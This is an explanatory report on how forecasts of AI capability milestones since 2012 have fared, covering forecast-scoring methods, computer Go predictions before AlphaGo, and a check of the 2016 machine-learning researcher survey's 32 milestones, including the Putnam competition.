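# How forecasts of AI capability milestones have fared since 2012

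## Capability milestones, and how a forecast of one is scored

An AI capability milestone is a stated thing that an AI system can do, such as beating a world champion at Go or scoring 50% on a named test. People have forecast such milestones since the field began, and since 2012 enough forecasts have included dates and numbers for others to check their accuracy. Forecasters have underestimated some advances and overestimated others. In August 2021, forecasters in a contest expected the best AI system to answer 12.7% of the questions on MATH, a test built from high-school mathematics competitions, by June 2022. The result was 50.3%, according to *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt 2023), by the Berkeley professor who commissioned the forecasts. In 2016, machine-learning researchers gave even odds that a robot would match a shop worker at folding laundry within 5.5 years. Levermore (2023)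 reviewed their forecasts in February 2023 and judged that no robot yet could. Which group made the worse forecast depends on how confident each was, so a scoring method has to account for confidence.

The year 2012 matters because the usual way of building AI systems changed. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin with a neural network, a program whose behaviour comes from millions of numerical settings that a training procedure adjusts on examples. Neural networks were already decades old, and the novelty was mostly scale: over a million labelled photographs, and graphics chips fast enough to process them. Researchers applied the same method to speech, translation, games and text, and results kept improving as they added data and computing power. Forecasters could measure and project some of these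 quantities. But one general advance could also raise scores on many tests at once, so a forecaster who missed it would be wrong about all of them. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), which presents the 2016 survey behind the laundry forecast, reports that 67% of respondents thought progress had been faster in the second half of their careers. The median career was six years long.

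### Benchmarks and resolution

Many milestones are scores on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. MATH is one benchmark, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level, is another. The state of the art is the best score published on a benchmark by a given date. A benchmark reaches saturation when the best systems score so near its maximum that their scores no longer show which is better.

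Other milestones are not defined by a test score. Grace and colleagues defined their laundry milestone as folding laundry "as well and as fast as the median human clothing store employee". The blog Planned Obsolescence argued in 2023 that people often care more about achievements of this kind, such as translating like a fluent speaker or proving new theorems, than about test scores. That seems right, but it is harder to tell whether such a milestone has been reached than to look up a published score. Somebody has to decide how well and how fast the median employee folds, and whether a robot in a demonstration video matches that.

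That decision about the answer, made under rules set in advance, is called the question's resolution. Metaculus, a website where the public forecasts future events, words its questions so that people know before and after the event which outcomes count. The 2016 survey used a looser standard. Respondents estimated when a task would become "feasible", meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. Levermore had to guess feasibility from public results, and allowed an extra year for the work. He judged that 10 of the 32 milestones had happened, and gave a 90% range of 7 to 15.

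Benchmarks do not remove the problem entirely. Readers of Steinhardt's post argued over whether to count a system that ran computer code while solving MATH problems and scored 84.3%. Steinhardt had accepted 69.6% as the state of the art for June 2023. One reader replied that the underlying competitions forbid calculators and that a comment from early 2022 had ruled them out. Another could find no such restriction in the text of the Metaculus question. A measure can also be discontinued before a forecast is scored. AI Digest's survey for 2025 included a question on whether OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' persuasion risk. OpenAI dropped the category in April 2025, so the question has no answer, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

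### "When will it happen?" and "what will the score be?"

A forecaster can predict when a milestone will be reached by naming the year by which it has a 50% chance, or by giving the chance that it happens within, say, ten years. Logically these are the same question, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers answered them differently. In Levermore's example of composing a top-forty song, the median researcher asked for a time gave a 50% chance at ten years, but the median probability for "within ten years" was 27.5%. Because it was unclear which wording produces better forecasts, Grace and colleagues averaged the two. Their published figure for laundry is therefore 5.6 years, while Levermore's figure, taken from the first wording alone, is 5.5.

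Nobody can measure the error in a "when" forecast until the milestone arrives. If the predicted date passes without it, the forecast may be off by a month or by thirty years.

Asking what the best score will be on a set date avoids this, because there will be some best score on that date and the error can be measured in percentage points. But readers can't tell from a 38-point miss how many years early the result came unless the forecasters also gave figures for later dates, as the MATH contestants did for each June up to 2025. Saturation also hides errors. If forecasters expect 95% and the best system scores 99%, the error is only 4 points, even if that system could have handled a much harder test.

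### Medians, intervals and percentiles

A careful forecaster spreads probability over the possible answers instead of naming one. The median forecast is the date or score that the forecaster thinks the outcome is as likely to exceed as not. For a group, it usually means the middle answer, sometimes with adjustments. Metaculus, for example, gives recent forecasts more weight. A credible interval is a range that the forecaster thinks has a stated probability, often 90%, of containing the outcome. Over many forecasts, about nine in ten of a well-calibrated forecaster's 90% intervals should contain the outcome. Steinhardt says that most novices make their intervals too narrow.

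The outcome percentile shows where the true result falls in the forecaster's distribution. Suppose someone forecasts the best score on an imaginary test at the end of next year as follows, with the probability spread evenly inside each middle band.

| Score | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Below 40% | 5% | 5% |
| 40% to 50% | 20% | 25% |
| 50% to 60% | 50% | 75% |
| 60% to 70% | 20% | 95% |
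| Above 70% | 5% | 100% |

The median is 55%, and the 90% interval runs from 40% to 70%. If the score is 65%, the first three bands and half of the fourth lie below it, which puts the result at the 85th percentile (75 + 10). That is somewhat high but unremarkable. A score of 75% would fall beyond the 95th percentile, and the forecaster would need to explain it.

A result above the median score means the forecast underpredicted progress. For dates the direction is reversed, since a milestone that arrives early falls at a low percentile of the forecaster's distribution over years. A single percentile is also weak evidence of skill. A person who spreads probability evenly from 0 to 100% and sees a result of 50% scores exactly at the 50th percentile, despite having treated every result as equally likely. Over many questions, a calibrated forecaster's percentiles should be spread evenly, and a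 cluster near the top on score questions means consistent underprediction. Steinhardt's own forecasts for June 2023 came out at the 41st percentile on MATH and the 66th on MMLU, which are respectable results, but two are too few to establish calibration.

### The Brier score

For yes-or-no questions the usual measure is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Take a forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance:

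- If it happens, the score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09.
- If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49.

A forecaster's overall score is the average of their scores across many questions. A perfect record scores 0, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25. Levermore adds that picking probabilities at random would score about 0.33, which is worse than always answering 50%.

Because the gap is squared, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 70% chance, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Claiming 90% worsens the expected score to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, and claiming certainty worsens it to 0.30. A scoring rule that favors honest forecasts in this way is called proper.

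The 2016 forecast gave even odds on the laundry robot, which scores 0.25 whether or not the robot arrives. This one result therefore hardly counts against the researchers, though a run of such misses would. The 2021 MATH forecast was much more confident. According to Planned Obsolescence, the forecasters thought it extremely unlikely that any model would pass 20%. If "extremely unlikely" meant a 5% chance, then once a model passed 20%, their forecast would have scored 0.95², or about 0.90, close to the worst possible score.

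Metaculus uses a different rule, based on the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what actually happened. In the version its *Scores FAQ* calls the Baseline score, higher is better, and a 50% forecast on a yes-or-no question scores 0. A 70% forecast scores about +49 if the event happens and about −74 if it does not. The best possible score is +99.9 and the worst is −897. A Brier score can never be worse than 1, so the logarithmic rule penalizes forecasters who are nearly certain and wrong far more heavily.

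No scoring rule corrects for easy questions. Muehlhauser (2019) points out in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* that a forecaster can look impressively calibrated by assigning a 50% chance of heads to each toss of a fair coin. Scores are most informative when several people forecast the same questions, or when their scores can be compared with those of a naive method.

### Kinds of forecast, from hardest to easiest to score

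**Offhand remarks** are the hardest to score because they rarely include a probability and often contain no checkable claim. Muehlhauser cites a 1964 forecast that automation would have advanced to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, and asks whether a machine that did well only on IQ tests would qualify. Remarks may also differ from what people would say if pressed. In 2022, Steinhardt had the impression from hallway conversations that experts underestimated progress even more than the contest forecasters did. A year later, using formal forecasts made for small rewards, he found that AI experts did better than generalists. He attributes this partly to effort, and says that the experts who register forecasts may be better forecasters than those who don't. Recollections after the event are even weaker evidence, because a report of having been surprised is not a forecast.

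**A show of hands** at a conference at least gives a date and a count. But it doesn't record how confident people were, and they can see their neighbours' hands before raising their own. Often nobody writes down the exact wording of the question.

**A survey** puts the same written questions to a defined group and can collect probabilities. Its weaknesses are that respondents may not represent the group and may not think hard about their answers. Grace and colleagues invited all 1,634 authors they could contact from two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 (21%) replied. Respondents and non-respondents were similar in seniority and country of origin, which gives some reassurance that the sample was representative. But the questionnaire took only 12 minutes, and respondents were paid for finishing it, regardless of accuracy. The AI Digest recruited its 421 respondents mainly through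 its newsletter and posts on X. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030, so their median is a poor measure of the field's view.

In **a bet**, whoever is wrong loses money, and both people must agree on terms and a deadline. The odds give a bound on the probability each person assigns to the event. Someone who risks $100 to win $300 breaks even at a 25% chance, so presumably that person thinks the event is at least that likely and the other person thinks it is at most that likely. Neither has stated a median or an interval, and bets leave out forecasts on which people agree.

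**Tournaments and forecasting platforms** leave the fullest record because their questions have fixed wording and their forecasts are dated probabilities, often whole distributions, that are eventually scored. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 gathered 169 domain experts and superforecasters, generalists with a proven record of accurate short-term forecasts. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the median of the group's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by roughly one standard deviation. But scoring can take a long time. Only 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes at the time of that analysis, and 69 of 111 Metaculus questions on AI had clear answers by June 2023, according to a count on the website of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. A platform's software can also distort the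 record. One participant recalled that Hypermind, which hosted the MATH contest, had limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, which would make them look more certain than they were.

**Trend extrapolation**, which continues a measured past rate of progress, is the easiest kind of forecast to score because anyone with the same data can recompute it. It also supplies the naive comparison that Muehlhauser found missing from most older forecasts. Across the 38 resolved XPT questions, which covered energy and weapons as well as AI, individual forecasters did no better than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. The Forecasting Research Institute attributes this partly to slow-moving variables and to rare events that did not happen, so the result may not carry over to AI benchmarks, where scores can jump. Extrapolation also gives a single figure with no probability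 attached, unless someone adds a margin of error based on past misses. It requires past data, which can be scarce or missing. MATH was seven months old when the contest forecasts were made public, and the researchers of 2016 had no series of scores for laundry folding at the speed of a shop employee.

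## 2012 to 2016: Computer Go

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and try to surround territory. In October 2015 AlphaGo, a program by the London company Google DeepMind, beat the European champion Fan Hui by five games to nil. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, by four games to one. DeepMind says this came a decade earlier than many experts expected. Several people had predicted when it would happen, and most of their predictions were off by less than a decade.

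### Why chess methods failed

A chess program lists every legal move, every reply, and so on, as far ahead as the computer allows. It gives each final position a value and works back to the move that leads to the best position. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, searched about 200 million positions a second.

Go has far more moves to search than chess. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016), which introduced AlphaGo, gives figures of about 35 legal moves per turn over 80 turns for chess, and about 250 over 150 turns for Go. That makes roughly 35⁸⁰ ≈ 10¹²³ possible lines of play in chess and 250¹⁵⁰ ≈ 10³⁶⁰ in Go.

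No computer can search every line of play in chess or Go, so a program has to stop early and judge the position it has reached. In chess, adding up the pieces (one point for a pawn, three for a knight) and a bonus for good placement works well enough. Go stones are all alike, and a stone's value depends on whether the opponent will eventually capture its group. Feng-hsiung Hsu, one of Deep Blue's builders, estimated in IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007) that working out whether one group will be captured could require searching 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions, and a typical game may have more than ten such groups at once. From about 2000 to 2006, faster processors barely improved Go programs, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

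### Random games, then neural networks

In 2006 the programmer Rémi Coulom introduced Monte Carlo tree search, which needs no formula for judging positions. *Go-bot, go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014) describes how it works. The program follows a promising branch of its tree of positions to the edge, then plays random legal moves for both sides until the game ends. It adds the win or loss to the record of every position along the branch, extends the tree by one position, and starts again. If random games after move A end in a win 73% of the time, and those after move B 54%, A is probably better. The program splits its random games between moves that have done well and moves it has hardly tried. When the search ends, it plays the move with the most wins, because 65,000 wins in 100,000 games is better evidence than 7 in 10.

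Programs played better when they ran more simulations, so faster hardware helped again. In 2009 the program Fuego beat a top professional on a small 9-by-9 board. Coulom's program Crazy Stone beat a top professional on the full board after receiving a four-stone handicap, meaning four free moves at the start.

AlphaGo kept the tree search and added two neural networks. The first, the policy network, assigns a probability to every legal move. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from KGS, an online Go server, and it predicted the expert's move 57.0% of the time, against 44.4% for the best earlier system. DeepMind then improved a copy of this network by having it play against earlier versions of itself, and used the improved copy to generate 30 million new positions. DeepMind trained the second network, the value network, on these new positions to estimate who will win from the position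 alone.

At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo takes the move with the highest Q + u. Q is the average result of earlier simulations through that move. The bonus u is proportional to P / (1 + N), where P is the policy network's probability for the move and N is the number of visits so far. Moves that look good to the policy network therefore get tried early, and the bonus shrinks as visits accumulate. A new position gets the value

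V = (1 − λ)v + λz

where v is the value network's estimate and z is the result of one quick simulated game. An even mix (λ = 0.5) worked best. On a single machine, AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs.

### The dated forecasts

Hsu wrote in 2007, when the best Go programs could not beat good human players, that a world-champion-level machine could be built within ten years. He was right about the date but wrong about the method, which he expected to be Deep Blue's brute-force search on hardware a million times faster. The leading Go programmers of the day dismissed that approach. Hsu also knew that Herbert Simon had made a ten-year forecast for chess in 1957 that took forty years to come true.

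In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in the strength of Go programs and predicted superhuman play in four years. Brundage reported this forecast in *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before the Lee Sedol match, and judged that Yamashita was off by one year.

The most pessimistic forecasts came from a show of hands in June 2012, at the Association for Computing Machinery's celebration of the centenary of Alan Turing's birth. About 33 winners of its Turing Award were due to attend. A moderator asked when computers would win at Go, starting with distant dates and moving closer in ten-year steps. People raised their hands for the distant dates, and a fair number did so for ten years. One man drew laughter when he chose less than ten years.

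There are good reasons not to lean on this. "Ninety years" could mean "about 90 years from now" or "at some point in the next 90", and people in the room seem to have understood it differently. Someone who thought "ten years at most" might have raised a hand at ten and lowered it at "less than ten". Counting down from high numbers may itself pull answers upward. Many people never raised a hand. And the computer-chess pioneer Ken Thompson had just told the audience how everyone but him had once been too optimistic about chess. (Thompson's own date for chess had been 2011, fourteen years after Deep Blue's win.)

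Coulom, a leading expert on computer Go, told Wired in May 2014 that it would take "maybe ten years" for programs to match the best humans. Two months later Schaeffer and colleagues, who had built Fuego, wrote that progress had slowed but that programs would "eventually" reach that level, without giving a date.

In December 2014 Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey reported a neural network that beat the traditional program GNU Go in 86% of games without using search, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked Michael Bowling, whose program had essentially solved a form of poker, how long superhuman Go would take. Bowling said five years at most. Brundage published this recollection only after Fan Hui's defeat.

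| Forecaster | Made in | Forecast | Compared with March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu | 2007 | Within ten years | Correct |
| Yamashita | 2011 | Four years | About a year too soon |
| Turing centenary audience | June 2012 | Mostly ten years or more | Six or more years too late, if taken literally |
| Coulom | May 2014 | "Maybe ten years" | About eight years too late |
| Schaeffer and colleagues | July 2014 | "Eventually" | No date to score |
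| Bowling | Early 2015 | Five years at most | Correct |

Hsu and Bowling gave only upper limits, which are easier to get right than a single year. Hsu would also have been correct if a program had won in 2008. None of the six gave a probability, so Brier scores can't be calculated for them.

### What the trend implied

Anyone could have repeated Yamashita's exercise in 2012. The program Zen19 had climbed on KGS from 1 dan in 2009 to 5 dan in 2012 (dan are the grades of strong players), according to the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go*. Grace (2013) found in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* that programs had improved by about one stone of handicap, or about one amateur grade, a year for three decades.

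Professional grades lie closer together. On the conversion that computer-go.info uses, each is worth a third of a stone, and a top professional, 9 dan, equals an amateur 9 dan. So in mid-2012 Zen19 had about four stones to go:

(9 − 5) stones ÷ 1 stone per year = 4 years, or mid-2016.

A gap of five stones gives a projected date of mid-2017. Using Zen19's faster pace of four grades in three years gives mid-2015. Rating systems differ by a stone or two, so the projected date could move a year or two either way. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, well inside that range. Fan Hui was a 2-dan professional, about 6⅔ dan on the amateur scale, and the same calculation puts a program at his level in early 2014, more than a year and a half before AlphaGo beat him.

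This makes the trend look better than it was, because a good starting point is easy to choose in hindsight. Progress was uneven: in one series of challenge matches that Grace examined, the handicap that programs needed fell from seventeen stones to thirteen in a single year, and in another three years it did not fall at all. Progress also slowed after 2012. Crazy Stone's four-stone win puts it at about 5½ dan, since computer-go.info counts a four-stone handicap as 3½. Someone who extrapolated from that rating in July 2014 would have predicted the start of 2018, nearly two years too late.

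A forecast's accuracy also depends on which event counts as the milestone. Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, dates superhuman play to 2017, when AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player. By that standard, Yamashita's forecast was two years off.

Silver and colleagues wrote in 2016 that people had thought a win over a professional was "at least a decade away". Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, wrote in the anniversary essay *From games to biology and beyond* (2026) that the win over Lee Sedol came "a decade before many experts thought possible". Coulom's 2014 forecast of ten years roughly supports the first claim, but it makes the win eight years early, not ten. To be off by a full decade, a forecaster had to name 2026 or later, and the only people on record as doing so are those who raised their hands at twenty years or more in 2012. In Scientific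 American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat*, from January 2016, Toby Manning, the referee of the Fan Hui match, said the feeling among Go players had been "another 10 years or so". That may well be true, but he said it after the result. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion on computer Go.

### Hardware, people and data

AlphaGo was still a big jump over other programs. Running on a single machine, it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap and won 77% of the games, a lead worth about four years of progress at the earlier pace. Brundage argued that much of the jump came from resources nobody had previously spent on Go.

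The largest version of AlphaGo used 1,920 ordinary processors (CPUs) and 280 graphics chips (GPUs). The version that played Fan Hui used 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. Brundage found no earlier program that ran on more than about 36 CPUs, and only one that definitely used GPUs, Facebook's darkfmcts3, which used up to 64. In DeepMind's own tests, AlphaGo with 48 CPUs and one GPU had an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, of around 2,200, while the largest version was well over 3,000. Silver and colleagues equate a 230-point gap with a 79% chance of winning, or about one amateur dan, which suggests that the extra hardware alone added at least three dan. According to Brundage, the one-GPU version was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and the commercial version of Zen, and perhaps no stronger than the latest experimental Zen.

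That comparison is a little unfair to AlphaGo because DeepMind ran the hardware tests at two seconds per move, while the ratings for Crazy Stone and Zen came from a tournament at about five seconds. It is also unclear whether the older programs could have used a cluster that size. Grace's 2013 data show gains of around 100 Elo points per doubling of computation, with smaller gains as programs got stronger and on clusters without fast shared memory. Brundage wanted somebody to run Crazy Stone or Zen on comparable hardware, which would have helped settle the question.

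Effort and data need adjusting for as well. DeepMind had 15 to 20 people on AlphaGo, where most Go programs were the work of one person, a pair or a university group. It also had the KGS games, and Brundage pointed out that nobody could tell how much AlphaGo owed to them until DeepMind trained a version without them. DeepMind did this in 2017. The new version learned only by playing itself and won 89 of 100 games against the one that had beaten Ke Jie, so human games turned out to be unnecessary. (Learning from as few games as a human plays is a much harder task, and the 2016 survey asked about it separately.)

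After these adjustments there is still a real gain from the neural networks, though its size is uncertain. The cleanest evidence is a test in which hardware for searching played no part on AlphaGo's side. The policy network, choosing moves with no search, won 85% of its games against Pachi, a 2-dan program that simulated 100,000 games per move. The best earlier network of this kind had won 11%. If the two tests were comparable, the improvement is about 660 Elo points, or nearly three dan. Later work also needed less hardware than AlphaGo's cluster might suggest. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, trained a program called KataGo to roughly the level of a strong professional, or just above the best humans, in a week on several dozen GPUs. (Those GPUs did the training, while Brundage's figures are for playing, so the numbers are not directly comparable.)

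Brundage concluded that AlphaGo was perhaps a few years ahead of the reported trend, and that forecasters should have expected some improvement on the trend if a large company made a serious attempt. According to one attendee, game-AI experts at a gathering about a year earlier had agreed that an effort by Google or a similar firm could speed up progress. Coulom's guess of ten years may have been sensible for what one or two programmers could do, but it left out the chance that somebody would assign twenty people and a data centre to the problem.

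### Predictions for the Lee Sedol match

DeepMind announced the Fan Hui result on 27 January 2016, six weeks before AlphaGo was due to play Lee Sedol. Lee said he was confident of winning "at least this time". Hajin Lee, secretary general of the International Go Federation, gave each side a 50% chance in Scientific American's round-up. Jonathan Schaeffer, co-author of the July 2014 article, said he would bet on Lee Sedol. He thought AlphaGo lacked experience, and noted that Deep Blue's line of chess machines had taken eight years to go from beating grandmasters regularly to beating Kasparov. He added that AlphaGo might reach the top within a year or two.

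Brundage instead plotted AlphaGo's rating against the number of GPUs and extended the trend from two seconds of computation per move to about five minutes, close to what the match would allow. This 150-fold increase in computation gave a projected rating of around 3,500, about Lee Sedol's level. He assumed that extra computation would keep raising the rating at the same rate, and he did not account for any improvements DeepMind had made since October. Brundage thought AlphaGo had "a very good chance" of winning.

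AlphaGo won the match by taking the first three games. Hajin Lee's forecast has a Brier score of 0.25, and the others can't be scored because they included no probabilities. Schaeffer picked the wrong winner, but his estimate of a "year or two" was less than two years too long. Coulom's estimate, made twenty months earlier and without the Fan Hui games as evidence, was off by eight years.

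## 2016: Thirty-two milestones put to machine learning researchers

Seven weeks after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Katja Grace and her colleagues began asking machine-learning researchers when computers would be able to do 32 other tasks, from winning at poker to proving theorems good enough for a top journal. Most of their predicted dates were within ten years, so we can now use the survey to check how well specialists foresaw progress in their own field.

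Each researcher got four randomly chosen tasks, in one of two wordings that AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) gives in full. Some researchers estimated how many years it would take until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and the others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. Between 24 and 52 people answered for each task, split between the two wordings, so some medians come from only a dozen or so answers.

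Under the first wording, the median 50% date was at most ten years away for 28 of the 32 tasks, and all of those dates had passed by mid-2026. The exceptions were translating a newly discovered language from a single parallel text (20 years), writing a bestseller (30), matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition (35) and proving top-journal theorems (50). If each task's probability rises in a straight line between its three dates, the median answers imply about 18 successes by mid-2026. This is fewer than 28 because a task has only an even chance of being achieved by its 50% date. The ten-year probabilities from the second wording add up to about 13 successes, so whether the researchers were too optimistic or too cautious about 2026 may depend on the wording.

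### Levermore's score

Levermore scored the answers to the first wording in February 2023, when forecasts for the first 5.5 years could be checked. He estimated that the researchers had expected about nine milestones to be met by then, and he counted ten. He calculated a Brier score of 0.21.

The researchers had given no probability for 5.5 years exactly, so he rounded down to the last of the three points they had passed. A task with a 10% chance at three years and a 50% chance at ten counts as 10%. He also used 10% for the four tasks whose 10% date was still ahead. That leaves 24 tasks at 10%, of which six had happened; seven at 50%, of which three had happened; and poker at 90%, which had happened:

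(6 × 0.9² + 18 × 0.1² + 7 × 0.5² + 1 × 0.1²) ÷ 32 = 0.21

(Another copy of the post, Levermore's *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (2023), prints 0.19, but his table and rounding rule reproduce 0.21.)

He warned that rounding down penalizes the researchers unfairly, but it does so only on tasks that happened and helps them on tasks that didn't. Angry Birds, a game of knocking down towers with a catapult, had a 50% date of four years and a 90% date of six, so a straight line between them gives about 80% at 5.5 years. Rounding lowered that to 50%, which helped the researchers because he ruled that no program had yet reached the milestone. With straight lines for every task the score is 0.22, so the two effects nearly cancel.

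He tested whether the researchers' dates tended to be too early or too late by shifting them all. Making them 1.5 times later worsened the score to 0.27 (0.26 in his summary), and making them 1.5 times sooner worsened it to 0.29. The same test with straight lines gives 0.23 and 0.25. The unshifted dates still score best, but by little more than the effect of one doubtful ruling, since changing a single task given a 10% chance from "not met" to "met" adds 0.025 to his score. His 90% range is 7 to 15 milestones met, so the score could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.34 if all the doubtful tasks were ones he had set at 10%.

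It is also unclear how well the researchers knew which tasks would come first. Levermore shuffled the forecasts among the tasks once, got a score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that they did know. But that score was worse than the average over all possible shuffles, which is about 0.27, and roughly one shuffle in nine would do as well as the researchers or better. Four of the eight tasks they had given at least a 50% chance had happened, compared with six of the other 24, so their ordering held some information. However, a forecaster who gave every task a 29% chance, the researchers' own average, would have scored about the same as they did.

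He interpreted the errors as showing that AI had advanced faster than the researchers expected in text generation and coding, and more slowly in games and robotics.

### The games

Slow progress in games is a surprising result so soon after AlphaGo. The wording of the tasks explains part of it.

| Task | Years to 10%, 50%, 90% | Chance within ten years (second wording) | Levermore, February 2023 |
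|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 1, 3, 5.5 | 70% | Met |
| Beat the best players on new Angry Birds levels | 2, 4, 6 | 90% | Not met |
| Beat the best StarCraft 2 players half the time, from video of the screen | 2, 5, 10 | 70% | Not met |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2, 5, 10 | 40% | Not met |
| Beat the best Go players after only as many games as they have played | 3.5, 8.5, 19.5 | 10% | Not met |
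| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | 5, 10, 15 | 50% | Not met |
| Play a random computer game like a novice after 10 minutes | 5, 10, 15 | 25% | Not met |

The researchers' best forecast was for poker. Pluribus, a program by Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, beat top players at Texas hold 'em in work published in July 2019, three years after the survey. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) also count this milestone as met. The milestone required only play good enough to win a tournament, so beating top players in an experiment meets it.

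The accuracy of the poker forecast depends on how one combines the answers. The plain median under the first wording is three years, which is exactly right. Grace and colleagues pooled both wordings and averaged everyone's probabilities, which gives 3.6 years, or about the start of 2020. Zhang and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers from the same survey and took the median of the curves' parameters, which gives mid-2021, two years too late.

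The choice matters even more for Atari. In March 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 beat the human benchmark on the standard set of 57 Atari games. The plain median forecast was mid-2026, the pooled figure early 2025, and the curve-fitting figure late 2033, so if Agent57 met the milestone, it came between five and thirteen years early. Zhang and colleagues count the milestone as met, but Levermore marks it unmet. The wording is ambiguous, since "all Atari games" could mean every game released for the console. Accepting Agent57 seems fairer, because researchers had long used the 57 games as their test and DeepMind's human scores came from a professional game tester, as the task required. Doing so would raise Levermore's Brier score to 0.24.

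StarCraft 2 is a fast war game in which players can't see the whole map. In 2019, DeepMind reported that its AlphaStar program had reached "grandmaster level", the top league of players. The task required even results against the very best players using only video of the screen, but AlphaStar got its information about units through a software interface, so "not met" is right under the task's wording. A lenient judge could say that the milestone came more than a year before the median date.

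Angry Birds was the task researchers expected soonest in the pooled figures, and it is the clearest case among the games of a forecast that was too early. But the question was about feasibility, and the lack of a winning program may reflect low interest more than the game's difficulty, as with computer Go before DeepMind took it up.

The other three tasks limit how much practice a program may have. Needing a lot of practice was a known weakness of the methods of the time. Respondents read in the survey that AlphaGo had probably played a hundred million games against itself, and Lee Sedol perhaps 50,000 in his life. They gave the Go task an even chance within 8.5 years under one wording of the question, but only a 10% chance within ten years under the other.

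### The Putnam competition

The Putnam is an annual contest for undergraduates in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Entrants have six hours to solve twelve problems worth a total of 120 points. In December 2025, 4,335 students entered, the median score was 2 and the top score was 110, according to the Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026).

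In 2016 the researchers' median forecast for when AI would match the contest's best entrants was 2051, and they gave it only a 10% chance of happening by 2031. The best evidence that AI has already done it comes from the contest's own graders. MathArena, a testing project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, arranged for the official jury to mark six AI entries to the 2025 contest. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that the strongest, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, scored 86%, or about 103 points. That would place it among the top three humans, though below the winner. The graders knew that the entries came from AI, which could have made them stricter or more generous.

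Other results are higher but leave more to argue about:

- Axiom's *From Seeing Why to Checking Everything* (2026) describes how the company received the 2025 problems from an official proctor as each session began. Its program proved all twelve in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Only eight were finished within exam time, however, and eight full solutions are worth 80 points. Axiom published the proofs, but the timing is its own account.
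- *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports Lean proofs of 11 of the 12 problems within nine hours, with a budget for each problem of up to 40 days' work by one Nvidia H20 chip.
- *Goedel-Architect* (2026) also reports 11, four of them with the help of a draft proof from another model. It credits a different system, Numina-Lean-Agent, with all 12.
- *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) reports 118 points on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90. Mathematical experts assessed the proofs, but the problems had been public for almost a year.

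AI reached the milestone in December 2025 if "as well as the best human entrants" means a score among the top few under official marking. That was nine and a half years after the survey and about 25 years before the median date. If the phrase means beating every student within the six hours, these results don't show that AI has done so. The first reading is closer to the task's wording, which uses the plural "entrants" and sets no time limit. On that reading, the researchers' forecast of a 5% chance of success within ten years has a Brier score of 0.90.

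### The 2019 survey

In autumn 2019, Zhang and colleagues again surveyed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, repeating 18 of the tasks with about 36 forecasts for each. They asked when somebody would achieve each task and make it public, a harder standard than feasibility, yet 13 of the 18 median dates moved earlier. The Putnam date moved 29.3 years earlier, roughly the size of the 2016 forecast's eventual error. The bestseller date moved from 2059 to 2034, possibly because of new language models, and the date for top-journal theorems moved 11.9 years earlier.

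The forecast for Angry Birds, however, moved later, from 2020 to 2022. Whether the changes as a whole are statistically significant depends on the test. The new respondents were still too cautious about Atari, predicting 2024 when DeepMind announced Agent57 only five or six months after the survey.

Zhang and colleagues did their own early check of the 2016 forecasts. For the milestones they tracked, the survey answers implied about four successes by January 2022, with a 95% interval of one to seven. The team counted two, poker and Atari, which is fewer than forecast but within the interval, so the shortfall could be due to chance.

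### The count in mid-2026

By this report's own count, at least 12 of the 32 milestones have been met. That includes Levermore's ten and the Putnam, and counts Agent57 as a success on Atari. The total may be higher, because the other twenty tasks were last judged in February 2023. The first wording of the question implied 18 successes by mid-2026, and the second implied about 13.

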